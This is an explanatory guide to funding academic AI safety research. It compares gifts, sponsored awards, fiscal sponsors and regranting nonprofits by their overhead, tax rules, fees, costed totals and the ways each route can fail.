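Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Grants to individuals* (2011), a foundation's grant to a person for travel, study or similar purposes is taxable unless it meets certain requirements. The foundation can avoid the tax by funding a public charity that runs the project and controls who gets the money. The charity's choice need not be completely independent of the foundation, according to the IRS's *Certain private foundation grants to public charities*. A foundation could therefore suggest a particular postdoc for a stipend, but the sponsoring charity must be free to choose someone else.

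If a donor-advised fund pays an individual, such as a professor, the charity holding the fund owes a 20 percent tax on the payment under the United States Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023). A manager who knowingly approves the payment owes another 5 percent, up to $10,000. Payments to universities and to fiscal sponsors that are public charities are normally exempt. Donor-advised funds pay many of Coefficient Giving's grants, so a researcher without a university or sponsor may have no easy way to receive one.

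The government proposed a broader definition of a donor-advised fund in 2023 but had not made it final as of May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966*. The new definition could cover an account that a charity keeps for one donor's contributions if the donor can make even non-binding recommendations about payments. A fiscal sponsor that lets a donor advise on a project's spending should check whether the definition would apply.

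### What sponsors charge

Fiscal sponsors usually charge a percentage of the money they receive for a project. Northeastern University School of Law gives a typical range of 10 to 15 percent of revenue for Model A, and 4 to 9 percent for Model C, which involves less work.

For projects that join after June 2026, Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* sets a fee of 15 percent of revenue under Model A and 10 percent under Model C. Software Freedom Conservancy, which sponsors free and open-source software projects, keeps 10 percent from most of them, but according to its *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement*, this generally doesn't cover all of its work. Some sponsors charge large projects a lower percentage. Social Good Fund's *Sponsorship Admin Cost* sets a Model A fee that starts at 8 percent and falls by one percentage point for every $500,000 of revenue in a calendar year, to a minimum of 3 percent.

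Three sponsors are especially relevant to AI safety:

- Ashgro works only on AI safety and typically charges 5 to 10 percent of a project's total revenue, depending on its size, staff and complexity. Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* quotes two of its clients, the research institute Timaeus and the information website AI Safety Info.
- Rethink Priorities typically charges new projects at least 14 percent, according to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*. It offers more help than a basic sponsor, including recruitment, event planning and work on grant applications.
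- Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit, charges about 7 percent of what a project spends and requires at least $100,000 of spending a year. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* lists a research partnership with a team in Oxford among its past and present projects.

| Sponsor | Fee | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Educopia | 15% (Model A) or 10% (Model C) | Revenue |
| Software Freedom Conservancy | 10% for most projects | Money received |
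| Social Good Fund | 8% falling to 3% (Model A), 6.5% falling to 3% (Model C) | Revenue in a calendar year |
| Ashgro | 5–10% (Model A) | Total project revenue |
| Rethink Priorities | From 14% | Not specified |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% | Project spending |

Most funders cap overhead as a percentage of direct costs, so a sponsor's fee on revenue must be converted before comparing it with the cap. Educopia's 15 percent of revenue equals 17.6 percent of direct costs, which exceeds the 15 percent that Coefficient Giving typically allows nonprofits. If Rethink Priorities' 14 percent is also a share of revenue, it equals 16.3 percent of direct costs. A project whose sponsor's fee exceeds the cap would have to negotiate a lower fee, find another donor for the difference, or budget some of the sponsor's work, such as running a hiring round, as a direct cost.

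Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* points out that under Model A the "fee" is an internal charge, since the project is part of the sponsor. It works much like a university's overhead, and a funder has good reason to treat it that way. A project would therefore have a weak case for calling the fee a direct cost on the grounds that it pays for a service.

Sponsors turn many projects away, so it helps to look for one early. The sponsors in the 2023 survey rejected nearly one project for every two they added, mostly because they lacked capacity. By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects. Convergence Analysis promises a decision within two weeks of an introductory call, though a project usually needs strong funding prospects before it applies.

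### From a funder through a nonprofit to a university

Suppose a foundation gives $500,000 to a nonprofit that makes research grants. They first sign a grant agreement that covers the purpose, reporting, overhead and the nonprofit's right to pass money on. The nonprofit then chooses a professor's project for $200,000 of the grant, and the professor's university approves a budget. The university and the nonprofit sign a subgrant agreement, and the university puts the money in an account for the project. The university reports to the nonprofit, which reports to the foundation.

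The nonprofit has to pass down to the university any term it can't meet without the university's help. If it owes the foundation a financial report in March, it needs the university's figures in February. If it must return unspent money to the foundation, it needs the right to recover that money from the university. It will usually also pass down the purpose, the end date, limits on political activity and any promise to publish data or code. Terms about the nonprofit's own work, such as how many grants it will make, can stay in its agreement with the foundation. The nonprofit should show the university the standard terms before signing with the foundation, in case the university objects.

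Universities classify a subgrant by its terms, as they do any other money. Most subgrants count as sponsored awards because of the terms that protect the nonprofit. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) says its money for universities comes as grants rather than unconditional gifts. In its 2015 programme, the Future of Life Institute made each year's payment on a multi-year grant depend on a progress report, and warned that a review committee would probably cut or end some grants. Columbia would probably treat that condition as a barrier and so classify the money as a sponsored award.

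The university may not automatically honour the original funder's overhead cap. Under Harvard University's *Policy for the Application of Indirect Costs to Sponsored Awards* (2013), staff look for the sponsor's published rate, and the sponsor is the nonprofit that signs the agreement. If the nonprofit has no policy, the grants office could ask for the full rate even though the money came from a foundation with a 10 percent cap. The nonprofit can publish its own cap, as the Cooperative AI Foundation did when it limited overhead to 10 percent of direct costs. It can also attach the original funder's policy to the subgrant agreement and state that it applies.

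Coefficient Giving sets its overhead limits by type of organisation, so it would presumably expect a university to stay within 10 percent on a subgrant too. But its subgrant rule restricts only what the main grantee charges, so the nonprofit should confirm the university's limit before offering it a subgrant.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for proposals stated a cap on overhead, but Open Philanthropy reported that some applicants still didn't know when, or whether, to negotiate it with their universities.

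### A university as the main recipient

A university can also pass grant money to a nonprofit. A professor might lead a project on detecting deception and want a nonprofit's engineers to run some of the experiments. The professor includes the nonprofit's work plan and budget in the proposal, and the foundation pays the university. The university then checks the nonprofit, signs a subgrant agreement with it, pays its invoices and reviews its work. The University of Louisville's *Subrecipient Monitoring Guidance* assigns duties to university staff at every stage from the proposal to the closing of the subgrant.

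The university first has to decide whether the nonprofit is a partner or a supplier. The nonprofit is a partner if its researchers design and run experiments, and a supplier if it only sells time on its computing cluster. Harvard doesn't count payments to contractors or individuals as subgrants.

Classifying a payment as a subgrant or as a purchase of services can change the overhead substantially. At a 60 percent rate on the current federal base, the university adds $30,000 to a $200,000 subgrant but $120,000 to a $200,000 bill for services. The distinction should matter less under a grant from Coefficient Giving, whose ban on overhead also covers subcontractors, though an ordinary purchase from a supplier may not count as a subcontract.

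The nonprofit also has overhead. For federal money, the University of Michigan's *Negotiation of Indirect Cost Rates for Subrecipients* (2024) lets a partner accept 15 percent of modified total direct costs without further paperwork, or negotiate a rate with the university. Michigan normally won't review a proposed rate until it has received the main award, so a partner that wants more than 15 percent may have to budget before it knows its rate. Federal guidance quoted by the University of California also forbids universities from pressing a partner to accept less than the partner's full rate.

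When a private foundation funds a project, its policy normally sets the partner's overhead rate. Under Coefficient Giving's usual limits, a nonprofit partner could receive overhead of 15 percent of its direct costs, while the university leading the project receives 10 percent of its own. The difference may be fair, since a small nonprofit has fewer other ways to pay for accounting and payroll, but the dean will probably ask the professor about it.

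A subgrant from a university may be a poor choice for a nonprofit with little cash. If the university pays invoices only after the work is done, the nonprofit has to cover its engineers' salaries in the meantime. The foundation can avoid this by making separate grants to the university and the nonprofit, if it is willing to manage both.

### How overhead stacks

When a nonprofit passes a funder's money to a university and both charge overhead, the university takes its overhead from what remains after the nonprofit's charge. Let A be the funder's payment, f the nonprofit's charge as a share of what it receives, and c the university's overhead as a share of direct costs. The amount left for research is A × (1 − f) / (1 + c).

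If a funder pays $500,000 and the nonprofit and the university each charge 10 percent, the nonprofit keeps $50,000 and sends $450,000 to the university. The university takes about $40,900 in overhead, which leaves about $409,100 for research. Together, the two charges equal about 22 percent of the research budget. If the university instead charged 60 percent on every direct cost, $281,250 would be left for research.

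Under Coefficient Giving's rule on subgrants, the university would receive the full $500,000 and have about $454,500 for research, the same as with a direct grant. The nonprofit still has to choose projects, write agreements and read reports, and it can ask the funder to pay for that work as a direct cost. Unlike a percentage charge, this cost wouldn't double if the grants doubled in size but not in number.

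The $50,000 limit in the federal overhead base reduces stacked overhead but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a university with a 60 percent rate passes $200,000 of federal money to a nonprofit that charges 15 percent. If all of the nonprofit's direct costs are eligible, about $173,900 pays for the work and $26,100 for the nonprofit's overhead. The university charges another $30,000, which is 60 percent of the first $50,000. Total overhead is then about 32 percent of the nonprofit's direct costs, compared with 84 percent if the university charged its full rate on the whole subgrant.

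A funder can also cap the combined overhead of everyone in the chain. The US agriculture department's research agency limits combined overhead on some awards to 30 percent of the total. When partners exceed the limit, Southern Illinois University reduces each one's overhead proportionally. The university's *USDA-NIFA Proposals with Subawards* gives an example with a $100,000 maximum, in which the university's overhead would otherwise be $150,000 and its partner's $30,000. After the cut, the university gets about $83,300 and the partner about $16,700. Partners on a Schmidt Sciences award could use the same method, since Schmidt's $100,000 limit appears to cover the whole project.

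### Nonprofits that fund academic alignment research

The Future of Life Institute ran an early and well-documented regranting programme. In 2015 it set out to distribute about $6 million of a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The institute funded 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. The projects included work at Berkeley and Oxford on how AI systems can learn people's preferences by watching their behaviour, and work at Carnegie Mellon on systems that explain their decisions. The institute paid project awards to the researchers' institutions. It expected most of these awards to total between $100,000 and $500,000, usually over two or three years.

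One of Musk's conditions was that the institute spend his donation evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, so any project shorter than three years would leave some of the money unused. Open Philanthropy's grant let the institute fund shorter projects without this problem. Some applicants were also encouraged to spread their work over a longer period, and many agreed.

Open Philanthropy's staff read proposals, discussed the programme with applicants and attended the review panel's final meeting. Open Philanthropy then set the grant amount to cover all the proposals the panel considered strongest. The panel judged the proposals, so this was different from giving the institute a list of professors to pay. A private foundation that wanted to be this involved in grants to organisations without charitable status would need legal advice about earmarking.

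The process also discouraged some applicants. Because of expert reviewers' comments, the institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing because the proposals were long for the money on offer. They stayed in, but some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy never learned why.

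A larger and more recent example is FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does its own AI safety research. In June 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended giving it $12 million to make grants for technical AI safety research, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*. FAR.AI funds academics and independent researchers, including Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley, who studies how to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than people. FAR.AI says in *Grantmaking* that it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals and considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record.

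The Cooperative AI Foundation has taken open applications and published more about its grant sizes. By its 2025 call, it had made grants of £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000. Its 10 percent limit on overhead allows a university about £13,600 of a £150,000 grant. Early-career researchers could apply for up to £100,000 for projects of up to a year, an amount that could cover a postdoc's salary at many universities.

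A nonprofit can also fund a doctoral student instead of a project. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 fellowship covers tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year for five years at US, British and Canadian universities, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. The fellowship also provides $10,000 a year for expenses such as travel and computing. The federal overhead base excludes tuition and fellowships. A US university that used the same base for this money could therefore charge overhead on at most the $10,000.

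## One lab budget costed by each route

Suppose an alignment lab at a US university has $500,000 in direct costs for one year of research. A funder could pay from about $543,000 to $728,000 for the same work, depending on how the money reaches the lab.

| Cost | Amount | In the federal overhead base? | Who pays it if the funder splits the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | $120,000 | Yes | University |
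| Doctoral students' stipends | $100,000 | Yes | University |
| Tuition | $40,000 | No | University |
| Server | $80,000 | No | University |
| Cloud computing | $100,000 | Yes | Fiscal sponsor |
| Contract engineer | $40,000 | Yes | Fiscal sponsor |
| Travel | $20,000 | Yes | Fiscal sponsor |

The university's negotiated rate is 60 percent, slightly above the average of about 59 percent reported in the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025). The University of Illinois has charged 58.6 percent since February 2026. Each percentage point changes the full-rate total by $3,800, so the lab would cost $714,700 instead of $728,000 at the 56.5 percent rate in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Facilities and Administrative Cost Rates*.

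The students work as research assistants, so the university charges overhead on their pay but not on their tuition. It deducts a gift charge of 8 percent from the gift. The fiscal sponsor keeps 10 percent of what it receives, the middle of the 5 to 15 percent range that Northeastern University School of Law calls typical. Where the funder caps overhead, the cap is 10 percent of all direct costs, like Coefficient Giving's.

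### The totals

| Route | Working | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored award at the full rate | $500,000 + 60% of $380,000 | $728,000 |
| Sponsored award under a 10% cap | $500,000 + 10% of $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Gift | $500,000 ÷ 0.92 | $543,478 |
| Split, university under the cap | $340,000 × 1.1 + $160,000 ÷ 0.9 | $551,778 |
| Split, university at the full rate | $340,000 + 60% of $220,000 + $160,000 ÷ 0.9 | $649,778 |
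| Everything through the sponsor, university under the cap | ($374,000 + $160,000) ÷ 0.9 | $593,333 |

If the university accepts a 10 percent cap on overhead, the other routes save little or nothing. The gift costs $6,522 less than the capped award, or about 1 percent, and the split costs $1,778 more. For a funder with a cap, speed and freedom are therefore better reasons than savings to choose a gift or a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy gave those reasons for its 2017 grant to BERI.

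The gift's small advantage depends on how the university classifies the engineer. If the engineer counts as a subcontractor, Coefficient Giving allows no overhead on the $40,000, so the capped award costs $546,000 and the gift saves only about $2,500.

Sending everything through the sponsor is the most expensive of the capped routes, because the sponsor takes a fee of about $41,600 on the $374,000 it only passes on to the university. Coefficient Giving's rule on subgrants would prevent this extra fee, since the sponsor would be the main grantee and the university its subgrantee. The total would then be $551,778, the same as for two separate grants.

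Without a cap, the split saves $78,222, all of it on costs in the overhead base. For example, a dollar of cloud computing costs the funder $1.60 through the university and about $1.11 through the sponsor. The server should stay at the university, which charges no overhead on it, because buying it through the sponsor would add $8,889.

But a funder with no cap has better options than splitting the money. Adopting a 10 percent policy would save it $178,000 if the university agreed, and making a gift would save about $184,500. The split makes most sense for a funder that can't use either option, perhaps because it needs deliverables and the university insists on the full rate.

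### The break-even gift charge

Let D be the direct costs, c the cap as a share of direct costs, and g the gift charge as a share of the gift. A capped award costs the funder D × (1 + c). A gift costs D / (1 − g), because the university takes its charge before the lab spends the rest. The gift is cheaper when

1 / (1 − g) < 1 + c, which means g < c / (1 + c).

With a 10 percent cap, the gift charge g has to be below 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1 percent. The assumed charge of 8 percent is within that limit, but Berkeley's 10.5 percent charge on research gifts exceeds it and would raise the cost of this lab to about $558,700.

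Some universities, including Stanford, add the charge to spending instead of deducting it from the gift. Stanford's 8 percent charge therefore brings the gift to $540,000, not $543,478. The break-even rate for a charge added this way equals the cap, 10 percent.

A sponsor's fee on revenue breaks even with the capped award at 9.1 percent, the same rate as a charge on the gift. The assumed fee is 10 percent, so the split costs slightly more than the capped award. With a 5 percent fee, the split would cost $542,421 and be the cheapest route in the table. With a 15 percent fee, it would cost $562,235.

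A gift is much cheaper than a grant that pays the full overhead rate. Overhead accounts for $228,000 of the $728,000 award, so a gift would cost less as long as the charge on it was below about 31 percent.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The theory group spends $480,000 on postdocs and research assistants and $20,000 on travel, and only the travel can go through the sponsor.

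| Case | Full rate | Capped award | Gift | Split, capped | Split, full rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | $728,000 | $550,000 | $543,478 | $551,778 | $649,778 |
| University waives overhead on cloud computing | $668,000 | $540,000 | $543,478 | $540,667 | $638,667 |
| Theory group | $800,000 | $550,000 | $543,478 | $550,222 | $790,222 |
| 15% cap | $728,000 | $575,000 | $543,478 | $568,778 | $649,778 |
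| Nonprofit that charges no fee | $728,000 | $550,000 | $543,478 | $534,000 | $632,000 |

Several universities have stopped charging overhead on cloud services. The University of Washington's decision saved grants $57,000 in overhead on every $100,000 of cloud services (*UW waives indirect cost on cloud services*, 2015). UNC-Chapel Hill announced a similar change from January 2023, partly because other universities were doing it and some sponsors were restricting the charge (*Change in F&A Recovery on Cloud Computing Costs*, 2022).

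Waiving overhead on cloud computing cuts $60,000 from the full-rate total. Cloud computing should then stay at the university, so splitting the money at the full rate saves only about $29,000. If the waiver also covers capped awards, the capped award becomes slightly cheaper than the gift, because the gift charge still applies to the cloud bill.

The professor should check what the waiver covers. UNC's applies to two account codes, one for cloud software and one for infrastructure from companies such as Amazon and Google. Fees for querying a commercial language model might fit either code or neither. Under the University of Illinois' *Modified Total Direct Costs (MTDC)*, the waiver also covers the campus computing cluster, so overhead might not affect a lab's choice between the cluster and the cloud.

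How a lab buys hardware can matter as much as a waiver. Nebraska's equipment threshold is now $10,000. If a lab there bought ten $8,000 workstations instead of one server, a 60 percent overhead rate would apply to all of them and add $48,000.

A theory group that spends almost everything on salaries has the most to gain from a cap, because every dollar is in the overhead base. The cap saves its funder $250,000, compared with $178,000 for the original lab. Splitting the budget with a sponsor saves little, less than $10,000 even at the full rate, because the group has only $20,000 of travel to move.

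Under a 15 percent overhead cap, the break-even gift charge rises to 15/115, or about 13 percent. A gift at Berkeley's charge would then cost less than the capped award. The assumed gift would save about $31,500, and the split about $6,200. Harvard FAS asks foundations for at least 15 percent overhead but exempts capital equipment, so this lab would cost at least $563,000 there.

In *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, the nonprofit BERI offers its help free to the academics it selects. If the lab's funder pays only for the cloud computing, engineer and travel, the capped split costs $534,000, the lowest total in any column.

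Someone also has to pay BERI's staff. In BERI's 2017 proposal, core costs were about 67 percent of contractor costs. At that ratio, $160,000 of help would require over $107,000 of core spending, more than the $96,000 the split saves against the full rate. BERI's 2024 ratio of management costs to programme spending was about 9 percent, excluding grants. At that ratio, the same help would require $14,400, which is most of the $16,000 saved against the cap.

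Whether a funder should count those costs depends on who else supports the nonprofit. If another donor has already paid for staff with spare time, helping one more lab costs very little. If the same foundation pays for both the lab and the staff, it should add the two grants before deciding the route is cheap.

### Costs the table misses

A capped award can cost the lab money that doesn't appear in the funder's total. At Harvard, a 10 percent cap falls short of the 15 percent minimum, which is $63,000 on this budget. If the university collects the full $50,000 that the funder allows, the professor has to find about $13,000, for example by charging part of their academic-year salary to the grant or using discretionary money. The gift wouldn't avoid the problem, because Harvard would charge its 15 percent assessment on it.

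Tuition can matter more. For a Stanford lab with two students, the lower tuition support on capped grants would cost almost $30,000 more, or about $33,000 with overhead, but the capped award would still be far cheaper than the full-rate one.

Delay is harder to price. Signing an agreement with a university usually takes much less than the months that people who favour nonprofits often complain about. Penn State's *Office of Sponsored Programs Processing Times* gives a median of 9 days for agreements with foundations and associations in the 2026 fiscal year, counted from when the office receives the agreement to when both sides have signed. The median for its category of industry gifts, grants and miscellaneous agreements was also 9 days, so these figures give no sign that gifts go through faster.

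Slow agreements are the main worry. In Penn State's engineering college, the median time for documents supporting incoming awards was 10 days, but a fifth took longer than 38 days. Michigan State University says that negotiating terms can take from a few days to a few months, depending on their complexity. If the lab needs another organisation's data, the data use agreement may delay it longer than the grant does. The median time for these agreements at Penn State was 51 days.

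None of these figures includes the time it takes to hire an engineer or buy a server once the money has arrived. BERI offers help with both, but its 2022 survey didn't ask users which kinds of help had saved them time.

Delays can outweigh small cost differences between the routes. The postdoc in this budget costs $10,000 a month, so a month without experiments because the cloud account isn't ready could cost more than the $6,522 saved by a gift, though a postdoc can usually find other work to do. The split costs $1,778 more than the capped award, so it would pay for itself if it saved the postdoc a week.

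The comparison should also include the professor's time. According to a survey presented at the National Academies, in 2018 faculty spent 44.3 percent of their research time on administrative requirements, about 12 hours a week. The survey covered federal awards, which have more rules than most foundation grants, so it probably overstates the burden here. But if an hour of the professor's time is worth $150, the money the gift saves equals about 43 hours. Negotiating a difficult gift letter, or reporting to both a university and a sponsor, could use up much of that time.

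### A procedure for choosing

1. **Find out whether the university will accept the funder's cap.** Under Stanford University's *Indirect (F&A) Cost Waivers*, a limit stated in a public call for proposals may be enough, even without a general policy. Stanford won't consider a waiver for a company, and it looks at a company's foundation case by case. If the university accepts a cap near 10 percent, start from a capped sponsored award.

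2. **Decide what the funder needs in return.** If it needs deliverables, control over the budget or the right to recover unspent money, rule out a gift. Otherwise ask for the gift charge and whether the university deducts it from the gift or adds it to spending. Compare the first kind with c / (1 + c) and the second with c. A gift may still be worth a slightly higher charge if the group expects to change direction.

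3. **Mark the costs that have to stay at the university.** These normally include students, tuition and postdocs who need a university appointment. Ask the department how long it would take to arrange each of the others. If it can hire the engineer and open the cloud account promptly, a second grant to a nonprofit has little purpose under a cap.

4. **If the university insists on the full rate, price a split.** Use its actual rate and exclusions, including any waiver for cloud computing. Move only costs that bear overhead, and include the nonprofit's fee or the cost of its staff.

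5. **Pay the university directly where possible.** If the money has to go through a sponsor first, ask the sponsor to charge for the work of making the subgrant instead of taking a percentage of it.

6. **Add the costs outside the grant.** Ask about tuition support, any minimum overhead the department has to make up, and the time to the first purchase or hire. If two routes are still within a few thousand dollars of each other, let the professor choose, since they will have to do the paperwork.

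## Where the routes fail and how to notice

A gift for the $500,000 lab costs the funder $543,478 only if the university agrees that the money is a gift. If the university records it as a sponsored award and charges the full 60 percent overhead rate, the same payment covers about $373,000 of direct costs. The lab loses nearly $127,000, more than the cost of the postdoc. Such problems are easy to fix while the letter is still a draft or the budget has not been approved.

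### A gift becomes a sponsored award

Reporting clauses are the first thing to check. A gift can usually require general progress reports, but at the University of California, requiring a technical report that measures results against a project plan counts against classifying the money as a gift. So does making payments depend on progress.

A requirement to publish code is easier to overlook. A funder of safety research may want everyone to be able to use the group's software, but the University of California treats a required open-source release as funder control over its intellectual property. That clause alone makes the money a sponsored award rather than a gift. The funder can delete the clause and rely on the professor's stated intention to release the code, provided it actually gives up the right to require the release.

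The University of Arkansas System's *Gifts vs. Grants or Other Sponsored Awards* (2025) requires staff to classify money as a gift or a sponsored award before the university accepts it. In doubtful cases, the fundraising, research and finance offices confer, with help from the university's lawyers. A professor should therefore hear of a problem before the money arrives, but may already have promised someone a job. If the fundraising office passes the funder's letter to the research office, the professor should wait for a written decision before hiring.

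The funder's conduct after the award also matters, because the Arkansas policy treats continuing control over the work as a sign of sponsorship. A programme officer can ask how the experiments are going but shouldn't approve them.

A published overhead cap protects even a funder that plans to make only gifts. If the university reclassifies the $543,478 but accepts a 10 percent cap, the lab receives about $494,000, which leaves it about $6,000 short. Without a cap, the funder has to rewrite the letter, add about $184,500, or accept a smaller project.

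### The waiver request comes too late

Some professors put 10 percent overhead in a proposal and plan to get the university's approval after the foundation agrees to fund it. This can't work at the University of Pittsburgh, which does not consider an overhead waiver once the proposal has gone to the sponsor (*Submit an Indirect Cost Waiver Request Early*, 2023). The dean must approve the waiver request, and so must the senior vice chancellor for research if the total budget exceeds $50,000.

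Under Governors State University's *F&A Rate Reduction Guidelines* (2019), if a professor bypasses the research office, the sponsor is still expected to pay the full rate, and the department has to cover whatever the sponsor refuses to pay. For the $500,000 lab, that could leave the department owing $178,000.

The warning sign is often an email in which the professor tells the funder that a 10 percent overhead rate will be fine. UC Santa Cruz's *Exceptions to standard indirect cost recovery* states that professors have no authority to negotiate or accept a reduced rate. Governors State also forbids professors to offer a reduced rate without prior university approval.

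The professor's evidence of a funder's lower overhead rate may not satisfy the university. Governors State accepts a nonprofit's lower rate without a waiver if the funder has published it or its grants office confirms it in writing. Confirmation from a programme officer, usually the person the professor knows, is not enough.

If the proposal has already been submitted, the professor should tell the grants office at once and ask whether the funder will accept a corrected budget before it decides. Otherwise the dean may have to cover the shortfall.

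An approved rate can also change later. Stanford University reserves the right to charge more on future projects and renewals if it learns that the funder pays another recipient a higher rate. A foundation that makes an exception for one university may therefore lose its discount at Stanford.

### The donor keeps control or names a person

A donor who deducts a gift from taxable income has to give up control of the money. Columbia University bases its gift policy partly on Publication 526, the US tax authority's guide to charitable deductions. Under its rules, a donor can't deduct a contribution meant for a specific person, even if a charity receives it. Otherwise people could pay a friend's salary through a university and deduct it.

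A university's decision to record money as a gift doesn't determine the donor's tax treatment. The University of California regards that as generally the funder's responsibility, so a donor who attaches unusual conditions needs separate tax advice. People who put money into a private foundation or donor-advised fund usually take the deduction at that point. The foundation or fund itself risks owing tax on certain payments to individuals.

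Supporting a professor's research differs from paying a chosen individual. Harvard University lets a donor direct a gift to a particular faculty member's work, provided the faculty member typically has broad discretion over the activities and spending. The University of California's checklist also allows named individuals to decide who does the work under a gift. A requirement that the funder approve changes to key staff suggests a sponsored award rather than a gift.

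At Columbia, requiring a particular person to do the work is a barrier to a gift. The university also objects to donors directing appointments. But a gift can depend on the university filling a professorship, which leaves the choice of professor to the university.

Suppose a donor wants Professor Ellery to hire a researcher called Dr Okafor. Giving the money "to employ Dr Okafor for two years" is likely to cause problems because it ties the money to one person. Giving it "for research on deception by language models in Professor Ellery's group, including postdoctoral salaries" lets the university hire the best candidate, whether or not that is Okafor. A private promise that she will get the job, or a demand for the money back when she leaves, would defeat the purpose of the careful wording.

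A foundation that cares mainly about choosing people can run a fellowship instead, if it meets the tax rules on grants to individuals. Stanford University charges no overhead on fellowships, but it treats money for research training as a sponsored project if it receives the award and picks the fellows itself.

### A fiscal sponsor closes

On 28 February 2024 the Open Collective Foundation, a US fiscal sponsor with more than 600 projects, announced that it would dissolve by the end of the year. According to Strode (2024), in *Open Collective Foundation Dissolving Effective 12/31/2024*, it had tripled in size during the COVID-19 pandemic without building the systems to support that growth, and it couldn't afford a remedy by the time it looked for one.

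Strode's *Important update* (2024), an email to one of the projects, gave the timetable. Projects could receive donations until 15 March, employ staff until 30 June, and spend or transfer their money until 30 September. That left them about two weeks to redirect donors and four months to find their staff another employer.

The projects could therefore keep the use of their money if they spent it or sent it to another charity in time. *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) reported in October that many projects had found new sponsors or formed their own charities, and that many others had shut down. By then the foundation had frozen all the projects' accounts on its online platform and had only one employee left to deal with the closure, which put anyone who had delayed the paperwork in a poor position.

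A project that moves to a new sponsor can also pay fees twice on the same money. If the new sponsor charges 10 percent of everything it receives, a $100,000 balance shrinks to $90,000, even though the first sponsor already took its fee. The project should ask the new sponsor to exempt transferred money.

Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, spun them out as separate organisations. A project can survive a planned exit like this more easily than a sudden closure, but it still needs its own legal entity, bank account and payroll before it leaves. Its funders may also have to agree to redirect payments they have promised.

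Late accounts, slow payments, and rapid growth with few administrators are all reasons to ask a sponsor harder questions. One user commented under the Open Collective Foundation's announcement that their group had been looking forward to applications reopening, which suggests the foundation had already stopped taking new projects. A pause like that can be sensible, but existing projects should find out why it happened.

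The exit terms a project agrees with its sponsor at the start should also cover the sponsor's closure, with a minimum notice period and the right to move everything to another charity. A funder can limit the damage by paying every six months instead of sending three years' funding at once. The same precautions make sense for a support nonprofit such as BERI, whose unrestricted reserves were small at the end of 2024.

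### Unspent money and professors who move

The route determines who controls whatever remains when a project ends or its leader takes another job.

| Route | Money left at the end | If the professor moves |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | Stays available for its purpose, usually with no deadline | Stays at the old university |
| Sponsored award | Returns to the funder if the agreement requires it | The old university may transfer the award, or the funder may make a new one |
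| Support nonprofit | Stays with the nonprofit for the agreed purpose | Can support the professor elsewhere if the purpose and the nonprofit allow it |
| Fiscal sponsor | Stays with the sponsor, or with the project if already paid out | The project can continue, subject to the new university's rules |

Gifts are the hardest funding to move when a researcher changes universities. Auburn University, for example, treats them as public funds and never lets anyone take them to another institution. If Ellery has $300,000 in a gift account at such a university and leaves, the money stays. The remaining students and colleagues can use it if the gift's purpose is broad enough to cover related work.

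A gift has no spending deadline, so it can also sit unspent without anyone noticing. UT Austin's internal audit *Research Gifts* found that the university could give its colleges more consistent guidance on managing these gifts, and it gave high priority to updating that guidance and developing a policy on donor intent. A donor shouldn't assume that a central office is watching the balance, and can ask for it once a year. If the balance hardly falls for two years, the donor should hold the next payment and ask why.

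When a professor changes universities, a sponsored award gives the funder more say but takes more work to move. UCLA (2022) tells new faculty to make every effort to transfer their existing outside funding. If that isn't feasible and some of the work will happen at UCLA, the old university should send UCLA a subgrant that covers the professor's effort. If the professor will keep working on the project but not at UCLA, they need an exception to UCLA's rules.

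When a professor transfers an award to a new university, that university may not have approved the funder's overhead cap, so the award can need a second waiver. Governors State University lists this kind of transfer as an acceptable reason to grant one.

When a funder lets the university keep unspent money, an overhead waiver can reduce the amount the department receives. Governors State cancels the waiver at the end of the project and deducts the waived overhead from the balance. If $1,500 was waived, the department gets $3,500 of a $5,000 balance and nothing from a $500 balance.

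### Research that should have gone through the university

Some professors send a research grant to an outside charity when their university requires the grant to go to the university. The University of California's *Requirement to Submit Proposals and to Receive Awards for Grants and Contracts* (1994) covers anyone who receives any part of their salary through the university or whose activities use its resources or facilities. They must submit funding proposals through the local contracts and grants office, and the award must go to the Regents, the university's governing board.

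The university can be a subcontractor in a joint project, but its award must include all the resources needed for the work its employees direct. The university wants to check things like research integrity, the protection of human subjects, intellectual property and the use of its buildings. It also wants to recover its direct and indirect costs.

Campus leadership can grant an exception in unusual circumstances if it decides that doing so serves the university's interests. The outside work has to be clearly separate from the professor's university duties. At UCLA, it can't overlap with the person's campus research, and the department chair and the dean must both endorse the request. UCLA can't make exceptions for holders of H-1B visas, a common work visa for foreign researchers.

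Stanford's *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment* normally prohibits active faculty from leading sponsored projects that another institution submits and manages. It allows multi-site projects if Stanford has a subgrant or a collaboration agreement. Harvard's *Statement on Outside Activities of Holders of Academic Appointments* (2000) generally requires projects led by full-time Harvard academics to run through the university, whoever pays for them. A dean can approve an exception, for example when a collaborator's institution is better placed to manage a joint project.

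These rules let a charity buy some things for a lab, but it isn't clear how much. Paying for a conference venue or a flight is hardly a research award, and paying an engineer to tidy up published code is also close to an ordinary purchase. Paying an engineer to spend a year running the lab's experiments under the professor's direction is harder to defend, because the University of California wants the resources for such work included in its own award.

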